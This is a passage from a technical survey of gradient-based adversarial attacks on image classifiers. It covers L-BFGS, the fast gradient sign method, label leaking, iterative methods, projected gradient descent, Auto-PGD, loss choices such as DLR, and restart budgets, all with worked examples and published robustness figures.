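Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" because random sampling so rarely found them. Tabacof and Valle tested how small these pockets were. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, added noise to each image 100 times at every noise level, and recorded the labels. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbation to move all the images out of the adversarial region. The adversarial examples were therefore not isolated points, although the original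 images kept their labels more reliably under noise.

Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, repeated the L-BFGS attack and got distortions of the same order as the original ones. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units, the mean distortion was 0.089 over 900 examples, compared with 0.065 in 2013. On VGG16, another ImageNet classifier, the mean was 0.0107 over 112 examples. Retraining the network, choosing other targets or searching more coarsely over c could each produce a difference like the one on MNIST, so small differences between published L-BFGS distortions are weak evidence about which model is more robust.

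### When the answer is only approximate

Szegedy and colleagues say that the penalty method gives the exact closest image when the loss is convex. With cross-entropy, that is true for a linear classifier with two labels. With more labels, cross-entropy pushes against every other label at once, including those that are well behind, and this bends the path slightly. In the full three-class example, the attack on C can get no closer than 0.3007, which is negligibly more than the true distance of 0.3.

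Curvature does more harm. In one example, the logits of two labels differ by f(x) = x₂ + x₁² − 1, the target wins where f is positive, and the search starts from (0.5, 0), where f is −0.75. The closest point on the boundary is about (0.885, 0.217), at distance 0.442. When c is a little above 1.005, the objective's minimum is at the unaltered image, but when c is a little below 1.005, the minimum jumps to a distance of 0.489. No value of c puts the minimum at 0.442, so even a perfect optimiser with the best c would overstate the distance by 11%. The minimum jumps because f rises slowly at first and faster later, so a short move adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, and only a longer move lowers the objective.

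L-BFGS finds only a local minimum, and which one depends on where the search starts. On the same example, a search that only goes downhill from the unaltered image does not move until c falls below 0.96, and then ends at a distance of 0.561. A search that starts from an earlier success and gradually raises c can reach 0.442, which is still a local minimum at c = 1.016. Using the squared distance avoids the problem in this case, and c = 1.15 gives 0.442 directly, but a more awkwardly shaped boundary could still cause it.

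Bisection assumes that all successful values of c lie on one side of a single threshold. On a deep network, a run can fail because L-BFGS got stuck or ran out of iterations, and bisection then rules out values of c that could have worked. The resulting distance is still a valid upper bound on the minimum distance to an adversarial example with the target label.

Cross-entropy has its own limitation, which is that its gradient fades as the attack succeeds. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, analysed the gradient at three stages of an attack. While the classifier is still confident in the old label, the gradient lowers that label's logit and raises the target's at full strength, so the attack starts fast. The gradient weakens as the classifier becomes unsure, and approaches zero once the classifier is confident in the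 target. This matters little if the goal is the closest image, because the search ends near the boundary, but it matters more if the goal is a confident error. In the two-label version of the linear example, a probability of 0.99 for B requires c = 0.05, a fiftieth of the threshold value, and the box constraint stops the image before it reaches that probability. Carlini and Wagner replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on the margin, and their attack succeeded on distilled networks that had resisted earlier attacks.

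By 2025 and 2026, the L-BFGS attack itself seems to have largely disappeared from new work, but parts of it remain. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) still presents the penalty form, with a trade-off constant on the distance, but solves the fixed-budget form. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), which aims for examples that transfer to other models, estimates second derivatives from differences between gradients, much as a quasi-Newton method does. *SORA* (2026) uses second-order information in fast adversarial training, where an attack must run on every batch and there is no time for a long optimisation on each image.

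## One gradient step: the fast gradient sign method and its targeted form

The L-BFGS attack can take thousands of passes through a network to alter one image. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), takes one forward pass and one backward pass. In this fixed-budget attack, the attacker chooses ε, the most that any pixel may change, and the method returns a change of that size without checking whether the label has changed or whether a smaller change would have been enough.

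### Deriving the step

Close to the image x, the loss for the correct label y is roughly linear in the change r:

loss(x + r, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + g·r

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker wants the highest loss, so r should make g·r as large as possible without moving any pixel by more than ε. Since g·r is a sum with one term gᵢrᵢ per pixel, and an L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. A pixel with a positive gradient goes up by ε and a pixel with a negative gradient goes down by ε:

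x′ = x + ε·sign(g)

Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g. The method then clips any pixel outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit. If the loss were linear, the clipped image would still have the highest loss available, because every pixel would have moved as far as the budget and the pixel range allow. An L2 step is no longer optimal after clipping.

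In the three-class example, the gradient of A's loss at (0.4, 0.5) is (0.62, 1.13), so both pixels increase. With ε = 0.15, the image becomes (0.55, 0.65). B's logit rises from −1 to 0.05 while A's stays at 0, so the label changes to B. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.591, but the actual loss is 0.722, because cross-entropy curves upwards as a wrong logit rises towards the correct one.

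### Aiming at a label

To aim at a label t, the attacker uses the target's loss and subtracts the step instead of adding it:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇loss(x, t))

For target B in the example, the targeted step gives the same image as the untargeted one. For target C, the gradient is (12.62, −3.87), so the step lowers the first pixel and raises the second. With ε = 0.15, the image becomes (0.25, 0.65) and C's logit rises from −3.9 to −1.35, still below A's at 0 and B's at −0.85. No change within this budget could reach C, which is 0.229 away in L-infinity distance. In a deep network, a failed step doesn't rule out that another change within the budget would work.

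The choice of target matters most when there are many labels. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) points out that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. It instead aims an iterative attack at the least likely label, which is usually very different from the correct one. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses a one-step version, "step l.l.", along with "step rnd.", which aims at a random label. When each pixel value could change by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, step l.l. reduced the accuracy of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, from 78.4% to 30.8%. That figure counts every wrong label as a success, so it doesn't show how often the attack produced the target label. Iterative attacks do so much more reliably.

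### The L2 form, and how long a sign step is

With an L2 budget, the best change for a linear loss follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε:

x′ = x + ε·g/‖g‖₂

In the three-class example, an untargeted L2 step must be 0.202 long to reach B, slightly more than the true distance of 0.2, because the cross-entropy gradient includes a little of C's slope and this turns the step away from the shortest route. The sign step is the same as it would be without C's slope, since including it doesn't change the sign of either gradient entry.

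A sign step moves a pixel by the full ε even if its gradient is almost zero. That costs nothing in L-infinity, but it adds up in L2. If all n values move by ε, the L2 length is ε√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 the length is

(8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74

That is more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5, and about five times the average distance at which Carlini and Wagner's attack reached random targets on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a sign step with ε = 0.25 can be as long as 7.0 before clipping, while their attack's average was 1.76. The L2 length of a sign step is therefore a very loose upper bound on the L2 distance needed to fool a model, and a table that lists it beside a minimum-distance attack's result mostly compares attacks with different goals.

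### When one step is exact

For logistic regression with two labels, the fast gradient sign step is exactly the most damaging change possible under an L-infinity limit. The loss depends on the image only through the weighted sum w·x + b, so its gradient is w multiplied by some number. Taking the sign removes the number's size and leaves the direction that moves the sum fastest within the limit. Goodfellow's group trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s on MNIST. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% after a step with ε = 0.25.

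*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) compares one sign step with a many-step attack on models trained on the Adult dataset of census records. On logistic regression, the two attacks gave identical results to the precision reported, both changing 14.33% of the predictions at the largest budget. On a small neural network, one step changed 18.58% and many steps changed 18.64%.

The exactness can fail when there is a third label, even if every logit is linear. A similar problem affected the untargeted L2 attack earlier. If C's constant in the three-class example is −0.1 instead of −1.6, C is slightly closer than B in L-infinity, but the untargeted step still moves toward B. With ε = 0.142, that step falls just short, leaving B's logit at −0.006, while a step toward C succeeds.

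The step can still have the right direction when the boundary is curved. In the curved example, the gradient at (0.5, 0) is (1, 1) and f is −0.75, so the linear approximation predicts that the label will change at ε = 0.375. This estimate is too long, since the label changes at 0.323, but that is the true L-infinity distance, so the direction is right. An L2 step from the same point crosses the boundary at a distance of 0.457, compared with a true distance of 0.442, because the shortest L2 route points in a slightly different direction.

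### The 2014 error rates

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the untargeted step on several models:

| Model | Data | ε | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

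A shallow softmax classifier is linear up to its logits. A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. An RBF (radial basis function) network responds strongly only to inputs near a stored point, so its confidence falls as the input moves away from that point.

A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the whole pixel range. Goodfellow's group defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits. For CIFAR-10, they had rescaled the data to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so their budget of 0.1 is not a tenth of the pixel range and can't be compared directly with today's 8/255. On ImageNet they needed much less. A change about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image made GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, give one photograph a new label.

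Averaging several networks hardly helped against the attack. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1% when the step used the gradient of the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it used the gradient of one member.

### The linearity argument

Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow's group argued that the networks were too linear. For a single weighted sum with weights w, the best change is r = ε·sign(w), which shifts the sum by

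w·r = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of pixels. For label B in the three-class example, m is 3.5 and n is 2, so with ε = 0.15 the logit rises by 1.05, exactly as it did above. Adding more pixels leaves the largest change to any one pixel at ε, but the shift in the logit keeps growing. With enough pixels, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

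The group also claimed that deep networks behave much like linear models, because designers choose components such as ReLUs that stay close to linear and so are easy to train. Their main evidence was that a single gradient step succeeded. They also moved one digit along the sign direction and found that a maxout network's logits changed almost linearly with ε and that the wrong labels held over a wide range of ε, which would not happen if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets. They argued that adversarial examples transfer because different networks all resemble the same linear classifier, and so should make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a shallow softmax model both got an example wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks.

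Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the original sum w·x also grows with n. If both grow at the same rate, extra pixels don't make the model easier to fool. They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear classifier on each version. Getting 99% of the digits misclassified took an L2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large size. Dividing by 28 and 200 gives a typical change per pixel of 0.16 in both cases, even though the larger images have about fifty times as many pixels.

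For a linear classifier, the L-infinity distance is the logit gap divided by mn. Goodfellow assumes that the gap stays fixed as n grows, whereas Tanay and Griffin assume that it grows with n. Enlarging an image mostly repeats existing information, which is when we would most expect the gap to keep pace with n. The experiment therefore shows that high dimension alone is not enough to make the distance small, but it does not show that the gap always keeps pace with n.

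Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. In each image, the left half is random noise and the right half is entirely black or entirely white, depending on the class. The trained classifier ignores the noise, so changing its prediction requires turning the right half grey and then the opposite colour, which anyone would notice. Their own explanation of adversarial examples is that a boundary can separate the classes well but still lie very close to the data if it tilts along directions in which the training images hardly vary.

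Some later theory supports the linear view. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) studied networks with one hidden layer and random weights. They scaled inputs with d values to have length √d, which keeps both the output and the length of its gradient roughly constant. They proved that the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. One gradient step of roughly constant length, about 1/√d of the input's length, therefore flips the sign of the output with high probability. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to networks with more layers. Both proofs are for untrained networks, and training can change this behaviour considerably.

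The evidence that the loss of a trained network is close to linear is mixed. If it were, a larger ε should keep doing more damage, but Inception v3's error rate under the fast method stayed between 63% and 69% as Kurakin and colleagues raised ε from 2/255 to 32/255. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared the directions of one-step and many-step changes on the same classifier and found an average cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. That is well above what two unrelated directions would give in so many dimensions, but a nearly linear network should score much higher.

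A network can also be both more linear and more robust. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) further trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples. This made its loss much less curved around each image and made the network harder to fool. With a budget of 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under one sign step but 0.2% under a 20-step attack, whereas the retrained network kept 61.0% and 56.9%. They then trained a network with a direct penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. At 8/255, it kept 36.3% accuracy under the 20-step attack, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training.

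These results conflict more with the slogan "too linear" than with the formula εmn. A network is vulnerable when its slope is steep relative to its logit gap, so a linear function with a gentle slope and a large gap is hard to attack. The linearity argument doesn't explain why training produces a slope that is steep relative to the gap.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, also argue that many small contributions add up, but inside the network. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap slightly, which is called superposition. An attacker can then change one feature a lot by slightly activating many that overlap with it. In small artificial networks, where Gorton and Lewis could control the amount of overlap, vulnerability generally rose with it,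 but they could not run that test on a real network.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that linearity does not easily explain why iterative attacks do so much better than single steps. They propose instead that the images a network confidently gives any one label spread through nearly the whole input space, so that every image would lie close to images with every other label. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they estimated that the set of images given one label has about 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072, compared with about 20 or fewer for natural images of one class.

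### Label leaking

The untargeted step uses the correct label to compute its loss, and this can ruin a measurement. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 partly on fast gradient sign examples and then tested it with the same attack. At a budget of 8/255, the attack raised the classifier's accuracy from 76.6% on clean images to 88.7%.

They call this label leaking. In the three-class example, the untargeted step at (0.4, 0.5) has the signs (+, +) if the correct label is taken to be A, (−, −) if it is B, and (+, −) if it is C, so the signs alone are enough to identify the label. Real gradients also vary from image to image, but a single sign step is regular enough for a network to learn the pattern when it trains on millions of examples.

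He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this directly. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on one-step examples until accuracy under a many-step attack collapsed to almost zero. Then they computed the step from a random label instead of the correct one. This should push the network away from the random label, but a network trained with a budget of 16/255 predicted that label more than 90% of the time. At 8/255 the highest rate was about 40%, well above the 10% expected by chance. They also found that one collapsed network used a single channel in its first layer (the output of one learned filter) to detect the perturbation. Removing that channel cut accuracy on one-step examples from 99.3% to 13.0% but hardly changed accuracy on clean images.

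Kurakin's group recommends keeping the correct label out of the attack. For testing, they recommend replacing it with the model's current prediction, and for training, they recommend step l.l. or step rnd. With step l.l. in both training and testing, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% at 8/255, so the attack no longer raised accuracy. Using the predicted label during training improved robustness much less. Accuracy under the fast method at 8/255 was 40.9%, compared with 37.9% for a network with no adversarial training. Leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their changes are less predictable.

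Leaking isn't always obvious. When Kurakin's group went back to the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014, they found that it leaked 79 labels out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than that, so the overall error rate still rose. Higher accuracy under attack than on clean images is a clear warning of leaking, but lower accuracy doesn't rule it out.

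The least likely label is also a rather weak target for training. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) recommends targeting the most confusing wrong label instead, and reports that this also prevents leaking, as does starting the step from a slightly randomised image. The later paper *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* finds that after a collapse, the label information in some images' perturbations can carry over to other images.

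One-step results are untrustworthy on a network trained against one-step attacks, even if those attacks don't use the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues examined an Inception v3 trained on step l.l. examples, which never use the correct label. The similarity between its one-step and many-step directions was 0.02, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary network. The loss had become sharply curved close to each image, so the gradient there poorly predicted how the loss would change across the rest of the perturbation budget.

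## Many small steps within a fixed budget: the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent

Instead of relying on one gradient, an attacker can take a short step, recompute the gradient at the new image and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues introduced two attacks of this kind in 2016. The basic iterative method works as follows:

1. Start from the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the correct label's loss at the current image.
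3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip every pixel so that it stays within ε of its original value and inside the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

The iterative least-likely-class method is the targeted version. It picks the label t that the classifier finds least probable for the original image, keeps that target throughout, and moves the pixels so as to lower the target's loss:

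x′ ← clip(x′ − α·sign(∇loss(x′, t)))

With pixels on a scale of 0 to 255, Kurakin's group used a step size of α = 1 and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. For a budget of ε = 8, this gives 10 steps. A pixel needs eight steps in one direction to reach the edge of the budget, so it can still get there after one step in the wrong direction.

Kurakin and colleagues ran both methods on an ordinary Inception v3, which classified about 78% of clean ImageNet images correctly. The table shows the model's accuracy under each attack, with the one-step attack on the least likely label included for comparison. An attack counts as a success if the model gives any wrong label.

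| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely label | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least likely label | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Iteration made the targeted attack far stronger, but the untargeted attack levelled off at about 26%. It isn't obvious why, since the basic iterative method later fooled an Inception v3 on every test image in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017).

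Training on one-step adversarial examples gave almost no protection against iterative attacks. An Inception v3 model that withstood the one-step attack targeting the least likely label after such training had only 3.0% accuracy against the iterative version at ε = 8.

### Why short steps help a targeted attack

Suppose an image has a single pixel with value 0.5, and the classifier assigns the target label only to values between 0.6 and 0.7. With a budget of 0.3, one full step moves the pixel to 0.8, past the target region. Steps of 0.03 move it to 0.53, 0.56, 0.59 and then 0.62, which is inside the region.

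Suppose the target's score peaks at 0.66. The short-step attack then continues to 0.65 and 0.68, where the slope reverses, and alternates between these two values, which both have the target label. Repeating the step of 0.3 would not have helped, because the attack would keep jumping between 0.8 and 0.5.

An untargeted attack can often overshoot the nearest wrong label and still succeed, because the label beyond it may be wrong too, but a targeted attack has to land in the target label's region, which may be narrow.

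Short steps can also follow a curve. In the curved example, the attack starts at (0.5, 0) and succeeds when f(x) = x₂ + x₁² − 1 becomes positive, which takes an L2 change of at least 0.442. With a budget of 0.45, a single gradient step ends at (0.818, 0.318), where f is −0.012, so it fails. Three steps of 0.15 end at (0.845, 0.287), where f is +0.001, so they succeed. They do so because each step follows the gradient at the current image, which turns towards the first pixel as the image moves.

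### Projected gradient descent

A fourth step of 0.15 in the same example would take the image to a distance of 0.597 and exceed the budget. Projection moves it back to the nearest allowed point, (0.857, 0.274), where f has risen to 0.008. In L2, projection shrinks the whole change until its length is ε. In L-infinity, it clips each pixel separately, as the basic iterative method already does.

With an L2 budget, shrinking the change and then clipping pixels to the range from 0 to 1 always gives an allowed image, because clipping only moves pixels back towards their original values. However, this isn't always the nearest allowed image.

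Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is a standard method for optimisation under constraints. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned it into the usual test of robustness by adding random starting points to the iterative attack:

1. Pick a random image within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
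3. Take a step of size α, using the sign of the gradient in L-infinity or the gradient scaled to unit length in L2.
4. Project the result back into the budget and the pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for K steps.
6. Restart from a new random image, up to R times, and count the attack as a success if any run succeeds.

The untargeted attack climbs the correct label's loss, so it is really gradient ascent. The targeted attack descends the target's loss.

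Random starts let the attack search more of the budget. Mądry's group also used them to study the loss, running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the budget would be, but their final losses were very similar. The group conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much better images. This has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network, although PGD fails badly on some others. Their 20-step attack left their network with 45.8% accuracy, and AutoAttack left a released version with 44.04% in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020).

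### The attack inside adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as two nested problems:

minimise over the weights: the average over training images of [max over allowed r of loss(x + r, y)]

PGD approximately solves the inner problem by finding a damaging image, and ordinary gradient descent on the weights handles the outer one. Danskin's theorem justifies treating them separately. At the worst image within the budget, the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the weights is also a gradient of the worst-case loss, so training does not need to differentiate through the attack. The theorem does not strictly apply, because networks with ReLUs have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but in practice the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

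Kurakin's group had tried training on iterative examples and seen no benefit. They suspected that much larger models were needed. Mądry and colleagues found some support for this on MNIST, where small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, while larger ones learned to resist the attack. They used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01 for MNIST, and a budget of 8 and 7 steps of 2, both on the 0 to 255 scale, for CIFAR-10. They used no restarts in training because each image gets a new random start every time it reappears.

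### Step size and momentum

An attack with K steps of size α can move a pixel by at most Kα, so a small step with too few repetitions never reaches the edge of the budget. Dong and colleagues set α = ε/K, which makes clipping to the budget unnecessary but means that a pixel falls short if its gradient changes sign even once. Other settings leave more room:

| Setting | Budget | Step | Steps | Furthest movement, as a multiple of the budget |
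|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | ε | ε/K | K | 1 |
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 8 | 1 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST training | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 testing | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5 |

With a random start, a pixel may begin at one edge of its range and have to move 2ε to reach the other, and only the last setting guarantees that the steps can cover that distance.

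*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports a case where PGD with steps of 0.01 was weaker than one fast gradient step on cybersecurity data, and became stronger only with steps of 0.05 or more. The paper attributes this to how the data were scaled. But the small step size may be enough to explain it, because ten steps of 0.01 can't move any feature by more than 0.1, while the fast gradient step uses the full budget of up to 0.3.

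With large steps, the attack keeps jumping over a peak, because a sign step is as long near the peak, where the slope is almost zero, as on a steep slope. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* explains this by writing the sign as each gradient entry divided by its absolute value. PGD is then a projected gradient method whose step sizes depend only on the current gradient, and such a method may not converge even on a convex problem. Scaling the steps by accumulated past gradients instead gives the optimiser AdaGrad. The paper's attack, AdaMI, also uses accumulated gradients and provably converges on convex problems, though attacking a deep network is not a convex problem.

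Momentum smooths the direction rather than the size of the step. Dong and colleagues keep a running total g of past gradients:

g ← μg + ∇loss / ‖∇loss‖₁

The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients have in the running sum g. Dividing each new gradient by its L1 norm stops a single large one from dominating, and the attack then steps along the sign of g. Momentum hardly changed the success rate on the network used to make the examples, which was already between 98.6% and 100% without it, but it improved transfer to other networks. Examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 48.8% of the time with momentum and 22.8% without.

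Momentum can also carry a targeted attack past its goal. In the one-pixel example, with μ = 1 and steps of 0.03, the running total reaches 6 by the time the image passes the peak. The attack then keeps moving up although the gradient now points down, and its tenth step ends at 0.80, where the single large step landed. The image had the target label at steps four, five and six, so an attack should check the label after every step, not only the last.

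*Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) tested a way to avoid projection. A Frank-Wolfe attack finds the allowed image that would be best if the loss were linear, then moves part of the way towards it. Any point between two allowed images is also allowed, so the attack never leaves the budget. The basic version reduced accuracy more than PGD did on both datasets and all three kinds of model. More elaborate versions did worse, possibly because they changed too few pixels.

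### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the tester chooses only the number of steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole budget, and halves the step size when progress slows. It therefore explores the budget first and then refines the best image found so far.

The attack reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints, which come closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 steps, they fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint the attack halves its step if either of these conditions holds:

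- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack kept the same step size at the last checkpoint and has not improved on its best loss since then.

After halving the step size, the attack goes back to the image with the highest loss so far. At the first checkpoint, it keeps its step size only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raised the loss. Eight halvings would reduce the step size from 2ε to ε/128.

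Auto-PGD also uses a little momentum. It computes an ordinary projected step, takes 75% of it, adds 25% of the previous move, and projects again.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes, on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Many of the exceptions were models with misleading gradients, on which a fixed step of 2ε worked best. The average gain was modest, with Auto-PGD reducing accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the most consistent fixed-step version, which used momentum and a step of ε/4.

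Gowal and colleagues also recommend shrinking the step, but on a fixed schedule. They start at 0.1 and divide by ten halfway through the run and again three-quarters of the way through. They use this schedule with Adam, an optimiser that adapts each pixel's step using running averages of past gradients. In their experience, the common choice of sign steps of about ε/10 with cross-entropy was never the best setting, but no single setting was best for every model.

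### Choosing the loss

In Croce and Hein's comparison, the loss mattered more than the step rule. Replacing cross-entropy with their own loss reduced average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD from 54.00% to 48.53%.

Cross-entropy can fail on a very confident classifier. Multiplying every logit in the three-class example by 1,000 leaves all the labels unchanged, but the logits at (0.4, 0.5) become 0, −1,000 and −3,900, and a computer rounds the probabilities of B and C to zero. The gradient of A's loss is then exactly zero, so an untargeted attack never moves. An attack aimed at B still works, because the gradient of B's loss is (−3,000, −4,000).

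This also happens with real models. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 79.67% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but only 41.16% against a targeted version with another loss. Croce and Hein showed that dividing the defended model's logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective against it.

Cross-entropy can also be higher for a failed attack than for a successful one, even when its gradient is usable. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives two altered versions of one CIFAR-sized problem with ten labels. In the first, the correct label had a probability of 30.25% and the runner-up 20.24%, so the attack failed with a loss of 1.196. In the second, the correct label had 34.74% but a wrong label had 57.45%, so the attack succeeded with a loss of only 1.057. This can happen because cross-entropy depends only on the correct label's probability, not on how the remaining probability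 is divided among the wrong labels.

An untargeted margin loss subtracts the correct label's logit from the highest wrong logit. It is positive exactly when the image is misclassified, but its size still changes when someone rescales the logits. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio, or DLR, removes this dependence:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the correct label's logit, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the three-class example, DLR is −1/3.9 = −0.256, and multiplying the logits by 1,000 does not change it.

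For a target t, replacing the highest wrong logit with z_t is not enough. If the attacker aims at C, which ranks third, the numerator and denominator are both 3.9 and the loss is −1. It stays at −1 for as long as A ranks first and C third, so it has no slope to follow. The targeted version therefore uses a different denominator:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

This needs at least four labels. With a fourth label at −5, the loss for target C would be −3.9/4.45 = −0.876, and it would rise as C gained on A.

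DLR sometimes did worse than the margin loss, but it never left a model with more than 5 points more accuracy, whereas the margin loss left up to 21 points more than DLR. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) likewise found no single loss reliable on every model. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss or DLR within one run lowered accuracy by a further 1.05 or 1.39 points on average, respectively.

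Newer attacks return to using probabilities instead of logits. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) used the margin between probabilities and found this stronger than earlier single attacks. Liu and colleagues first reduce the correct label's probability, then push down the competing labels one rank at a time so that the leading wrong label gains. They report better results than earlier attacks for the computation used.

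### One run for each likely label

Gowal's MultiTargeted attack maximises z_t − z_y for a different wrong label t at each restart. If there are too many labels to try, the attack uses only the wrong labels with the highest logits.

On three of four robust CIFAR-10 networks, targeting only the top two wrong labels clearly beat ordinary PGD with the same number of steps. A single run per label was also more effective than hundreds of ordinary restarts. Targeting the right label can make nearly every starting point lead to an error. If only a fraction q of starting points does, R restarts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴿ. At q = 1%, this probability is 18% for 20 restarts and 84% for 180.

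Croce and Hein's results agree. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 labels) and ImageNet, Auto-PGD with targeted DLR beat the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models, by as much as 12.48 points. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted attack, which had nine runs while the untargeted one had five. On MNIST, the untargeted version usually won despite having fewer runs. AutoAttack includes two forms of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and one with targeted DLR.

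The order in which an attack tries the labels also affects how long it takes. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* ranks labels by their estimated distance instead of their logits. On ImageNet, its attack ran five times faster than AutoAttack and succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did.

These methods count any misclassification as success, so their losses compare t only with the correct label. An attacker who specifically needs label t should maximise its margin over every other label, or at least check that the model's final prediction is t.

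### How many steps, and how many restarts

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so a 20-step run uses 40 queries. Gowal's strongest ordinary attack on CIFAR-10 used 180 runs of 1,000 steps, or 360,000 queries for an image that the model never misclassified.

The first few steps cause most of the drop in accuracy. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 56.1% after one fast gradient step, 50.0% after 7 PGD steps and 45.8% after 20. On another robust CIFAR-10 model, *MemLoss* (2025) reported 52.23% accuracy after 40 steps and 52.10% after 1,000.

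Restarts matter more when the loss has many separate peaks. On Mądry's MNIST network, increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%, while 20 restarts of 40 steps reduced it to 90.4% and 20 restarts of 100 steps reduced it to 89.3%. Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the optimiser, loss and step size with one run, then using the remaining computation for restarts.

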